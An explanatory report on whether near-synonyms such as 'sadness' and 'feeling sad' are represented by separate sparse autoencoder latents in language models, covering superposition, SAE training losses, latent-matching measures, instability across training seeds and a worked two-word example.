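# Whether near-synonyms such as "sadness" and "feeling sad" have separate features in a language model

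## What it means for two words to share a feature

A large language model is a neural network that processes text and predicts what comes next. It turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and these numbers contain the information the model has extracted from the text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside such networks, often use a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break activations into parts, called features. Many features seem to stand for a concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and found one feature that was active on mentions of Albert Einstein and another that was active on the phrase "make sure". Near-synonyms are a harder case, because "sadness" and "feeling sad" might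 share a feature or each have their own.

"Sadness" and "feeling sad" refer to the same emotion, and a reader who sees either one in a story learns much the same about the character, but their grammar differs. "Sadness" is a noun that names the emotion as a thing, so it can be the subject of a sentence without anybody in particular being sad ("sadness often follows a loss"). "Feeling sad" is a verb phrase that describes someone as being in that state, usually now and usually for a reason. The words that tend to follow also differ, with "of" or "and" after "sadness" and "about" or "because" after "feeling sad". That difference matters a good deal for a language model because its basic training consists of predicting the next word.

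"Sadness" and "feeling sad" can also differ in their number of tokens. Before a language model reads text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It keeps frequent words intact and splits rare ones. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which may be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". "Sadness" may be one token or several, depending on the model, while "feeling sad" is usually at least two.

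### Near-synonyms

In *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, Edmonds and Hirst (2002) describe near-synonyms as words so similar in meaning that they differ only slightly, but that a writer cannot swap in most contexts without changing the message in some way. Perfect synonyms, if they exist at all, are rare. Near-synonyms can differ in what they denote (a forest is larger and wilder than a wood), in style ("inebriated" is more formal than "drunk"), in the attitude they express ("skinny" against "slim"), or in which words they combine with (one can face a daunting task but hardly a daunting job). Edmonds and Hirst assume that near-synonyms belong to the same part of speech, which would rule out "sadness" and "feeling sad". They admit in a footnote, though, that defending this assumption properly would take many pages, because "Emily sleeps" and "Emily is asleep" mean the same or nearly the same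 thing. A wider sense of the term is more useful for language models because it includes pairs that differ in grammar but not in meaning.

The classic scheme for assigning several words to one concept is WordNet, a lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. Its basic unit is the synonym set, or synset. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) illustrates this with the word "board", which has one meaning in the set {board, plank} and another in {board, committee}. A synset records that a concept exists and which words express it, but does not explain the concept. Two words are synonyms in a given context if swapping them does not change whether the sentence is true. Because a noun cannot replace a verb or an adjective, this rule puts different parts of speech in separate sets.

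WordNet's scheme therefore gives "sadness" and "feeling sad" different but linked concepts. In Open English Wordnet, a free database of the same design with about 120,000 synsets, "sadness" belongs to three noun synsets: with "unhappiness" as an emotion, with "sorrow" as a state, and with "gloominess" as a quality. The adjective "sad" has three separate synsets. One of them, for experiencing or showing sorrow, includes the usage example "feeling sad because his dog had died" and has derivational links to two of the noun senses of "sadness".

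That answer depends on how finely the lexicographer divides meanings. In *WordNet*, Miller (1995) gave "sad" and "unhappy" as an example of synonymy, but in the 2024 release of Open English Wordnet, "sad" in the sense of feeling sorrow is the only word in its synonym set. Edmonds and Hirst point out that any two words are synonyms at a coarse enough grain, because every word denotes a "thing", and that no two words are at a fine enough grain. They also object to giving each near-synonym its own concept, because for "lie", "fib", "untruth" and their French relatives this leads to a hierarchy with entries such as "Small-Face-Saving-Deliberate-Untruth". They prefer one coarse concept for the whole cluster, with the differences between the words recorded underneath. An SAE could in principle learn either arrangement, and no one specifies which.

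### Activations, directions and superposition

Researchers represented word meanings as lists of numbers before today's language models existed. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2018) surveys systems that gave each word a single vector, placed so that words from similar contexts lay close together. A drawback of using one vector per word is that "mouse" sits between the rodents and the computer parts and pulls the two groups closer together. A modern language model computes a new vector for each token in its context at every layer, so "sad" after "feeling" and "sad" before "news" get different activations.

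It is less obvious where to look for the activation of a whole expression. When a word is split into several tokens, the model tends to reassemble it at the last one. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last token of multi-token words in the model Llama 2 7B, inserted it into a new prompt, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, it produced the complete word 64% of the time, although it could not repeat 22.6% of the words using vectors from any layer. The model seems to combine the words of ordinary phrases much less in its early layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied the same model using pairs of split words that ended in the same token, where the model had reassembled one word but not the other. They copied the output of a single early attention layer (attention carries information between tokens) from the successful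 run into the failed one. This closed about 51% of the gap between failure and success for split words, but only 6% for ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". "Feeling sad" is a tighter phrase than "the cat", and later layers may well combine its words, so the result does not settle how the model handles it. Anyone comparing it with "sadness" must therefore decide whether to look at the token "sad", at "feeling", or at both.

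Researchers usually assume that concepts correspond to directions within an activation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes the activation as a sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of a feature and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from older word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". If emotions work this way, a single direction for sadness may contribute to the activations of both "sadness" and "feeling sad", with other directions added for the grammar.

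The term "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would count mixtures such as "cat plus car" as well as "cat" and "car". Limiting the term to properties that people understand would exclude any that a network had discovered but people don't understand. They tentatively favoured defining features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The definition matters for near-synonyms because "sadness, as a noun" could be a single feature or a mixture of two.

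A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Each active feature then also registers slightly as several others, but this interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times in five, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. A real model with thousands of dimensions would have space for separate "sadness" and "feeling sad" directions,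 but that doesn't mean it would use the space that way. A feature also doesn't have to be a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition makes a model hard to read, because the individual neurons no longer match individual features. An SAE is a second, much smaller network that researchers train on the first one's activations to undo the packing. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a list of nonnegative numbers, most of them zero:

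$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero or, in some designs, everything below a threshold. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter list. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of SAEs, explains that an SAE's list may be longer than its input, but only a few entries in the list may be nonzero.

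Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes using too many entries, or using them too strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. In the simplest version, $S$ is the L1 norm, which for nonnegative entries is their sum. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this version on a one-layer language model, with 8 billion activations as training data and lists of 512 to 131,072 entries. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each activation. Neither loss has a term for meaning. If one entry comes to cover both "sad" and "sadness", it does so because that helped rebuild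 the activations accurately with few entries.

Each entry, together with its column in the decoder matrix, is a latent. The entry is the latent's activation on a token, and the column is its decoder direction, the vector it adds to the rebuilt activation when active. The dictionary size is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number active on a token. Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 latents, with an L0 of about 35, to 98,304 latents, with an L0 of about 44.

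*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) distinguishes latents from features. A latent is a component of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the language model itself represents and that one or more latents may capture. Many papers call latents features, but the distinction is worth keeping throughout this report.

Leask and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single latent, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Someone who took latents for features would conclude from the small SAE that "blue" is a basic unit of the network and from the larger one that "blue square" is,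 even though the network is the same.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) expresses the same distinction in a formula. It models training as choosing the number of latents $n_i$ for each feature $i$ to minimise $\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$, with the total number of latents fixed. Here $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the error that remains when it gets $n_i$ latents. A common feature that is hard to reconstruct can therefore get many latents while remaining one feature. The model relies on simplifying assumptions that real SAEs violate, including that each latent serves a single feature.

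### Three separate questions

To ask whether "sadness" and "feeling sad" have separate features is to ask at least three things.

A language model must represent "sadness" and "feeling sad" at least somewhat differently. Its predictions come from its activations, so if it predicts "because" after one expression and "of" after the other, the activations must differ somewhere. This leaves open whether the two representations also share something, such as a direction for the emotion, and how much of the difference, if any, concerns the emotion rather than the surrounding grammar.

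Whether an SAE gives the two words different latents is the easiest thing to check and also the easiest to misread. Different latents may only reflect the size of the dictionary, since a larger SAE often divides a concept among several narrower latents (feature splitting). Or a specific latent may have stopped a general one from activating on the cases the specific one covers (feature absorption). Shared latents don't prove that the model treats the words as the same, either. Leask and colleagues found a "make sure" latent in a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, but an SAE half that size had no similar latent. On text where the larger SAE's latent was active, the smaller SAE reconstructed the model's activations considerably worse, because it had left out information that GPT-2 represented. A distinction between "sadness" and "feeling sad" could be lost in the same way.

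The way an SAE is trained gives little evidence about whether the model uses two words differently. Bricken and colleagues point out that the loss does not use a direction's effects on the model's output, which is why they could later use those effects to check their results. How closely representation and use go together has to be measured. Busigin and Pinter compared ordinary single-token words with the same words split in two. The model's top next-token prediction was the same for both versions in 78% of cases in the fifth with the most similar late-layer activations, and in 24% of cases in the fifth with the least similar. The link is strong but imperfect even for two versions of the same word, and there is little reason to expect a tighter one for words that are merely close in meaning.

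The answer to each of these questions can be a matter of degree. Suppose, for example, that "sadness" activates a latent for sad passages, one for abstract nouns and one for words ending in "-ness", while the "sad" of "feeling sad" activates the same latent for sad passages, one for adjectives and one for reports of someone's inner state. The two words then share one of five distinct latents. Partial overlap like this is likely, because about forty latents are active on a typical token. The count also leaves out how strong the shared latent is. It might be by far the strongest in both sets, or so weak that removing it would hardly change the model's predictions.

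## How to measure whether two latents are the same feature

Checking whether "sadness" and "feeling sad" activate the same latent of one SAE is easy, because each latent has a fixed index. Two different latents that both respond to sad text are harder to interpret. They could be duplicates, two parts of one feature, or two features that a person would describe in the same words. Comparing latents between SAEs is also hard because their order is arbitrary, so the hundredth latent of one SAE need not correspond to the hundredth latent of another. Finding out whether both SAEs learned the same sadness feature therefore requires a way to match their latents.

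Suvorikova and colleagues define the similarity of two latents in three ways: by the directions they write, by the tokens on which they are active, and by their effects on the model's output. These definitions can give very different results for the same pair.

### Direction, activation and effect

Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$, and let $d_j$ be its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

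$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k) = \langle d_j, d_k \rangle$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It depends only on the SAEs' weights, so it can be computed without running any text through the model. Researchers often count a value of 0.7 or more (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) as a match.

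Co-activation similarity ignores directions and compares activations on a body of text:

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}$$

The sums run over all the tokens in the text. The numerator is large when both latents are strongly active on the same tokens, and the denominator removes the effect of each latent's overall strength. Because activations are never negative, the score lies between 0 and 1. In a text of four tokens, latents with activations (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2) are never active together, so their score is 0, even if their decoder directions are nearly identical. For activations (2, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0), the products add up to 7 and the squares to 9 and 6, so the score is $7/\sqrt{54}$, or about 0.95.

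Causal similarity compares what happens when a researcher removes each latent's contribution from the model's activation $a(x)$:

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big), \qquad s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_x \langle e_j(x), e_k(x)\rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_x \lVert e_j(x)\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x \lVert e_k(x)\rVert^2}}$$

$F$ is the rest of the model's computation, from that layer to an output such as the scores for every possible next token. The vector $e_j(x)$ lists how much each score changes when latent $j$ is removed. Two latents are causally similar if removing either one changes the same predictions in the same way on the same text. If one raises the predictions that the other lowers, their similarity score is negative.

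Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that decoder similarity and co-activation do not limit each other. In the first, every model activation lies along a single direction $g$ and varies only in strength. One latent handles strengths up to 2, another handles strengths above 2, and both write $g$. This SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, and its two latents have a decoder similarity of 1 but a co-activation of 0 because they are never active together. An SAE could treat mild and intense sadness this way. In the second construction, the model always writes two perpendicular directions together at equal strength. Each direction has its own latent, so the decoder similarity is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

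Causal similarity, by contrast, does depend on co-activation. If the rest of the model is approximately linear, so that a small change to the activation has the same effect on every input, then

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) \approx r_{jk}\,\cos\theta_{jk}$$

where $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the two directions *after* the later layers have transformed them. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation. With a co-activation of 0.95 and a transformed cosine of 0.5, it would be about 0.48. Real models are not linear, and the approximation gets worse as the removed contributions get larger.

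The later layers can also greatly change the angle between two directions. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example of two latents whose directions have a large shared part and small parts that point opposite ways. If the small parts are a tenth the size of the shared part, decoder similarity is 0.98. But if the shared part has no effect on the later layers, the two latents push the output in opposite directions. Perpendicular latents can also have identical effects.

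Because of the bound, latents for two near-synonyms can have a causal similarity near 0 even if the model treats the expressions as interchangeable. Suppose that a single SAE has one latent for the word "sadness" and another for "feeling sad". The two expressions hardly ever fall on the same token, so the latents have a co-activation near 0, and their causal similarity must also be near 0. Co-activation works best for latents that could explain the same text, such as the sadness latents of two different SAEs. For two latents of one SAE that respond to different words, it makes more sense to compare their directions and their average effects, measuring each latent on its own sentences.

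### Matching one latent with several

Scores for pairs also work badly when one latent splits into several. A latent with activations (2, 2, 2, 2) has a co-activation of 0.71 with each of its halves, (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 2). When a latent splits into three equal parts, its score with each part is only 0.58, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7. A researcher who looked for one good match would conclude that the second SAE had lost the feature, even though its three latents together activate everywhere the original did.

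Suvorikova and colleagues therefore match whole dictionaries at once, using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving piles of earth as cheaply as possible. Each latent gets a mass proportional to its energy, which is its average squared activation, and the masses in each dictionary add up to 1. Moving mass from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs $c_{jk} = 2(1-r_{jk})$ per unit. That is 0 if the two are always active in the same proportions and 2 if they are never active together. A transport plan is a table $P$ in which $P_{jk}$ is the mass that goes from $j$ to $k$. Its rows must add up to the masses of the first dictionary and its columns to those of the second. The chosen plan minimises

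$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,P_{jk}$$

plus a penalty that spreads the mass out a little. Dividing $P_{jk}$ by the mass of latent $j$ gives the share of $j$ that corresponds to $k$.

A split is easy to recognise in such a plan. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for sadness, while another has one latent for the adjective "sad" and one for the noun, and all three latents have the same direction. If the adjective accounts for 75% of the energy, the plan sends 75% of the single latent to the adjective latent and 25% to the noun latent. The co-activation scores are the square roots of these shares, 0.87 and 0.5.

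Absorption shows up in the plan as a latent in the second SAE that draws on two latents in the first, whereas each part of a split draws on only one. Suppose the first SAE has a general sadness latent, active on the noun as well as everywhere else, and a specific latent for the noun. In the second SAE, the general latent is inactive on the noun, and a single latent replaces both there. If the noun accounted for 20% of the general latent's energy, the plan sends 80% of that latent to its reduced counterpart and 20% to the replacement latent, which also receives all of the specific latent.

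These results hold for a few latents in isolation. In a full dictionary, mass assigned to one latent is unavailable to the others, and when costs are based on causal similarity, the absorption plan can even be reversed. Suvorikova and colleagues add that a large share does not prove that two latents mean the same thing or affect the output equally.

They tested the method on four small language models. For the smallest, TinyStories-1M, which was trained on simple children's stories, they trained five SAEs with 64 latents each. The SAEs differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights. Two latents from different SAEs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On stories about families, the plan sent 98.75% of one latent's mass to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the receiving latent's mass. The second latent therefore covers almost everything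 the first does and a good deal more, which a yes-or-no answer about whether they are the same feature would not show.

In the same five SAEs, the share of latents with a match in another seed depended heavily on the measure. With a threshold of 0.7, it was about 1% by decoder similarity, and by co-activation it was 29% on family stories and 31% on animal stories. These dictionaries are tiny, so the exact figures won't carry over to larger ones, but a percentage of shared latents means little without the measure and the text used.

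Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 and 6,144 latents on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model. TinyStories-1M SAEs had disagreed slightly more on family stories than on animal stories, but the larger models showed no consistent difference. Weak or rare latents contributed disproportionately to the disagreement. They carried about 10% of the energy but accounted for 28–40% of the transport cost, while the latents that carried about half of the energy accounted for only 16–29%. A latent specific to the phrase "feeling sad" would probably be among the weak ones, where different runs agree least.

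### Why labels are weaker evidence

Most published examples of latents come with a short written label. Researchers typically produce the label by giving a language model the texts on which the latent is most active and asking what they have in common. Two latents with the same label may not be the same feature, and a latent labelled with a concept may not be active on every word for that concept.

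In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a latent from its decoder direction, without any example texts. They compared these descriptions with the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. One latent in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was consistently most active on the token "forever", and the new method's description was also "forever". Its Neuronpedia label, "lasting, enduring, eternal states", instead suggests a concept that several near-synonyms share. Another latent, labeled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", was consistently most active on the word "lively".

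The token with the highest activation isn't enough to tell either, because the "forever" latent might still be weakly active on "eternal", and one would have to measure its activation there to find out. Meng and colleagues' method also gave near-identical descriptions to very different latents. It described one as "lessons learned" and another as "lessons", although the cosine between their directions was only 0.09. The method itself makes errors, and its best version agreed with the Neuronpedia labels in 52% to 81% of cases, depending on the test set.

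Identical labels are common even when experts write them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents from two models that researchers had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents. Much of this repetition is harmless, since those 101 latents come from 18 layers across the two models, and a latent in one layer cannot be the same as a latent in another. But ten latents labelled "she" came from a single layer and component, and readers can't tell from the label whether they are duplicates or respond to different uses of the pronoun.

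The usual way to grade a label would not expose the problem. A language model uses the label to predict which texts in a set activate the latent. "Sadness" could score very well both for a latent that responds only to the noun and for one that responds only to "feeling sad", as long as the other texts in the test have nothing to do with sadness. McCann proposes a stricter test but does not run it. The test pairs each latent with others that are active on much of the same text. For each pair, it uses one text that activates only the first latent and one that activates only the second. A good label should let the grader tell which text belongs to which latent. A label that fits both equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing.

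### SAEs that disagree with each other

Even if all these measures show that an SAE has separate latents for two expressions, another training run may produce a single latent for both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both methods matched the same two latents and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

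By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Agreement was lower for SAEs with more latents and for those with more latents active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local minima where training can end.

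A latent without a counterpart isn't necessarily noise. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activations well, but its nearest partner in the other SAE had a cosine of only 0.10. In contrast, both SAEs had a latent for adverbs of frequency, with a cosine of 0.97. The labels include "often" and "sometimes" in one SAE and "often" and "frequently" in the other. If the labels are accurate, a group of related words, including the near-synonyms "often" and "frequently", shares a latent that appears with both seeds.

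In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of a given SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure partly because the criterion is looser, as only the decoder directions had to match. The models and layers also differed. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports agreement under both a loose and a strict criterion, which makes such comparisons easier.

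The stable latents in GPT-2 ranged from ones for single words or tight clusters of synonyms to ones for broader concepts. The unstable ones mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. This is somewhat reassuring for research on near-synonyms, because a latent for a cluster of synonyms can be among the most reproducible, though some divisions between two synonyms may still not be reproducible.

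Although the unstable latents did not reappear individually, together they spanned much the same region of the activation space in every run. For example, three perpendicular latents in one SAE could span the same three-dimensional region as three latents in another SAE that point in different directions. If a latent in the second SAE pointed exactly midway between the first three, its cosine similarity with each would be only 0.58, too low to count as a match. So if two runs divide sad vocabulary differently, the SAEs may well be dividing the same information in the model in different ways.

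Several groups tried in 2026 to make separate training runs produce the same latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction, which made the dictionaries from two seeds more similar for Gemma 2 2B. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE.

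*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best set of activations for each input. Across two language models and two vision models, matched latents from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84, and their activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six other methods, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best competitor on each measure. In synthetic data with known features, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover more of the true features. Agreement between runs is therefore a useful sign that a method has found true features, although the synthetic data were built from sparse sums of directions, as SAEs assume, and real activations may not be. The new method also made finer distinctions. In Pythia-160M, it had several latents for baseball, including ones for team names,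 pitching and field positions, while a standard SAE had only one. Greater agreement between runs therefore does not mean that related words share a latent.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if separate training runs are guaranteed to yield nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The paper proves that matching directions don't guarantee matching activations. With some dictionaries, two encoders can use different latents for the same input and reconstruct it equally well. The conditions for avoiding this include accurate reconstruction, sufficiently varied combinations of latents, and nearly perpendicular directions among the latents that the data actually use together. Latents for "sadness" and "feeling sad" that point almost the same way would make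 the last condition hard to meet, because an SAE could swap one for the other with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

Nelson and colleagues modified the SAE to better meet these conditions, with mixed results. In Pythia-160M, the overlap between the sets of active latents in two runs was 0.40 for an ordinary TopK SAE (1 would mean identical sets). Allowing negative activations raised it to 0.63. Adding a penalty for overly similar directions lowered it to 0.53, and a more powerful encoder lowered it to 0.38. However, the version with all three changes reached almost perfect agreement on the simpler of two synthetic datasets.

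### A test for any two expressions

The measures and their weaknesses suggest a procedure for "sadness" and "feeling sad" that would work for any other pair.

1. Write a few hundred sentences for each expression, with different people, causes, tenses and styles. Match them where the grammar allows, as in "Her sadness lasted all winter" and "She was feeling sad all winter". Set half of them aside, so that the sentences used to find latents are not the ones used to test them.

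2. Add controls that change one thing at a time. "Her anger" and "feeling angry" keep the grammar and change the emotion. "She cried when the letter came" keeps the emotion and drops both expressions. "A sad excuse" keeps the word and loses most of the emotion. Without such controls, a latent for emotions in general, or for abstract nouns, could pass for a sadness latent.

3. Record the latents that are active on each expression, at every token from its beginning to the end of the sentence, along with their strength. Keep those that are active in most of the sentences for that expression and in few of the relevant controls. Compare the overlap between "sadness" and "feeling sad" with the overlap between "sadness" and "feeling angry". Check as well how accurately the SAE reconstructs each expression.

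4. If the strongest latents differ, compute their decoder similarity. Use co-activation and transport to compare latents from different SAEs on the same sentences, and keep in mind that a low co-activation between latents for two different words is no evidence of different meanings. Read the labels last, and test them on sentences that activate one latent and not the other. It is also worth checking how reliably each latent responds to new sentences like those that activate it (its sensitivity).

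5. Intervene on the model. Remove a shared latent's contribution from the "sadness" sentences and from the "feeling sad" sentences, and see whether the predictions for the following words change in the same way. For separate latents, remove each one from its own sentences and compare the average changes. Then replace one latent's contribution with an equally strong contribution from the other. If the predictions about the character's mood stay the same and only the grammar of the continuation suffers, the latents probably share an emotional meaning and differ in form. Do the same with an unrelated latent of similar strength, because any large enough change to an activation will disturb the output.

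6. Repeat everything with at least five other seeds and with both smaller and larger dictionaries. A latent that reappears in 95% of runs will turn up in at least four of five new ones about 98% of the time, so even this modest number separates most stable latents from accidents of training. Where individual latents fail to match, check whether the groups of sadness latents span the same region. If the two expressions share a latent in every small dictionary and have separate ones in every large dictionary, the division depends on the size of the SAE. If they separate in only some runs of the same size, it depends on the seed, and the SAE gives no firm evidence that the model itself draws the line there.

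## A two-word example of what training rewards

An SAE's loss has no term for meaning, so near-synonyms get one latent or two depending on which makes the loss smaller. The example in this section illustrates this with invented numbers and is small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a model's activation for "sadness" is always the same vector $u$, and its activation for "feeling sad", taken at the word "sad", is always $v$. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, so they are about 37 degrees apart. The two expressions are equally common and never occur at the same token. The example ignores the SAE's offsets and anything else the model represents at those tokens.

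If both expressions share a single latent, its best direction lies halfway between $u$ and $v$. Its cosine with each is $\sqrt{(1+0.8)/2}$, or about 0.95, and so is its activation on each. The part of each vector it doesn't reconstruct has a squared length of $1-0.9=0.1$. For any cosine $c$ between $u$ and $v$, this error is $(1-c)/2$.

With one latent per expression, the directions are $u$ and $v$, the error is zero, and only one latent is active at a time.

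The SAE could also have one latent for what the expressions share and another for how they differ. This resembles the arrangement Edmonds and Hirst prefer for near-synonyms. Because activations cannot be negative, in the simplest version the shared latent points along $v$ and the difference latent points at a right angle to it. "Feeling sad" activates only the shared latent. "Sadness" activates the shared latent at 0.8 and the difference latent at 0.6, which reconstructs $u$ exactly.

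| Dictionary | Latents needed | Average squared error | Average number active | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| One latent per expression | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared latent and difference latent | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The two dictionaries with no error differ only in sparsity, and any L1 penalty favours the one with a single latent per expression. TopK favours it too, since a second active latent takes up one of the $k$ places that could have improved the reconstruction elsewhere. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this preference for a general pair of latents under both methods, and shows that the loss falls steadily as the shared and difference latents change into one latent per expression. If the difference latent gradually turns towards "sadness" and replaces the shared latent on that word, the sum of activations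 there falls from 1.4 to 1.12 at the halfway point and then to 1.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a more general result for an idealised SAE that finds the best activations for each input instead of computing them with an encoder. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. The difference latent breaks this rule because it is active only on "sadness", where the shared latent is active too. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a real GPT-2 SAE and found no violations on text like its training data, but did find some on code and on French and German text.

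### Competition for dictionary slots

In this example, splitting the pair always lowers the loss if the SAE has an unused latent and the penalty is weak enough for any latent to be active at all. A shared latent has a slightly lower activation, which reduces the penalty, but its reconstruction error adds more to the loss than this removes. But dictionaries have a fixed size, so a latent used for the split is unavailable for anything else.

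*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* calculates how much each latent lowers the loss. In its simplest case, every feature is either absent or present at strength 1. A feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs, and a feature with its own latent adds only the penalty $\lambda$. A new latent for feature $i$, which occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens, therefore lowers the average loss per token by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. With $N$ latents, the loss is lowest when they cover the $N$ most common features.

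Suppose "sadness" and "feeling sad" together occur once in 10,000 tokens. Splitting them lowers the loss by 0.1 per occurrence, while a latent for an uncovered feature lowers it by nearly 1 if the penalty is small. The split is worthwhile only if every feature that still lacks a latent occurs less often than about once in 100,000 tokens. For an equally similar pair that occurs once in a million tokens, the threshold is about once in ten million tokens. Common pairs should therefore split before rare ones as dictionaries grow.

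Unequal frequencies delay the split. If "sadness" makes up 90% of the occurrences and "feeling sad" 10%, the best shared direction is only 3 degrees from "sadness" and 34 degrees from "feeling sad". The average error falls to about 0.03, so adding a second latent would reduce the error by only a third as much as before. But the error for "feeling sad" rises from 0.1 to 0.31, which means the shared latent loses nearly a third of the squared length of that expression's activation.

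Splitting can go much further than two latents. Some features vary continuously, like positions on a circle, and each extra latent can reduce their reconstruction error a little more. In a simulation from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, one common feature of this kind took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. A large family of common words for sadness might likewise take up latents that could have represented rare concepts.

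It is unclear whether this happens in practice. When the same researchers let the strength of their synthetic features vary, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They also found few nearly parallel latents in Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, whereas dividing a single feature among many latents should produce many of them.

### Do SAEs find "true features"?

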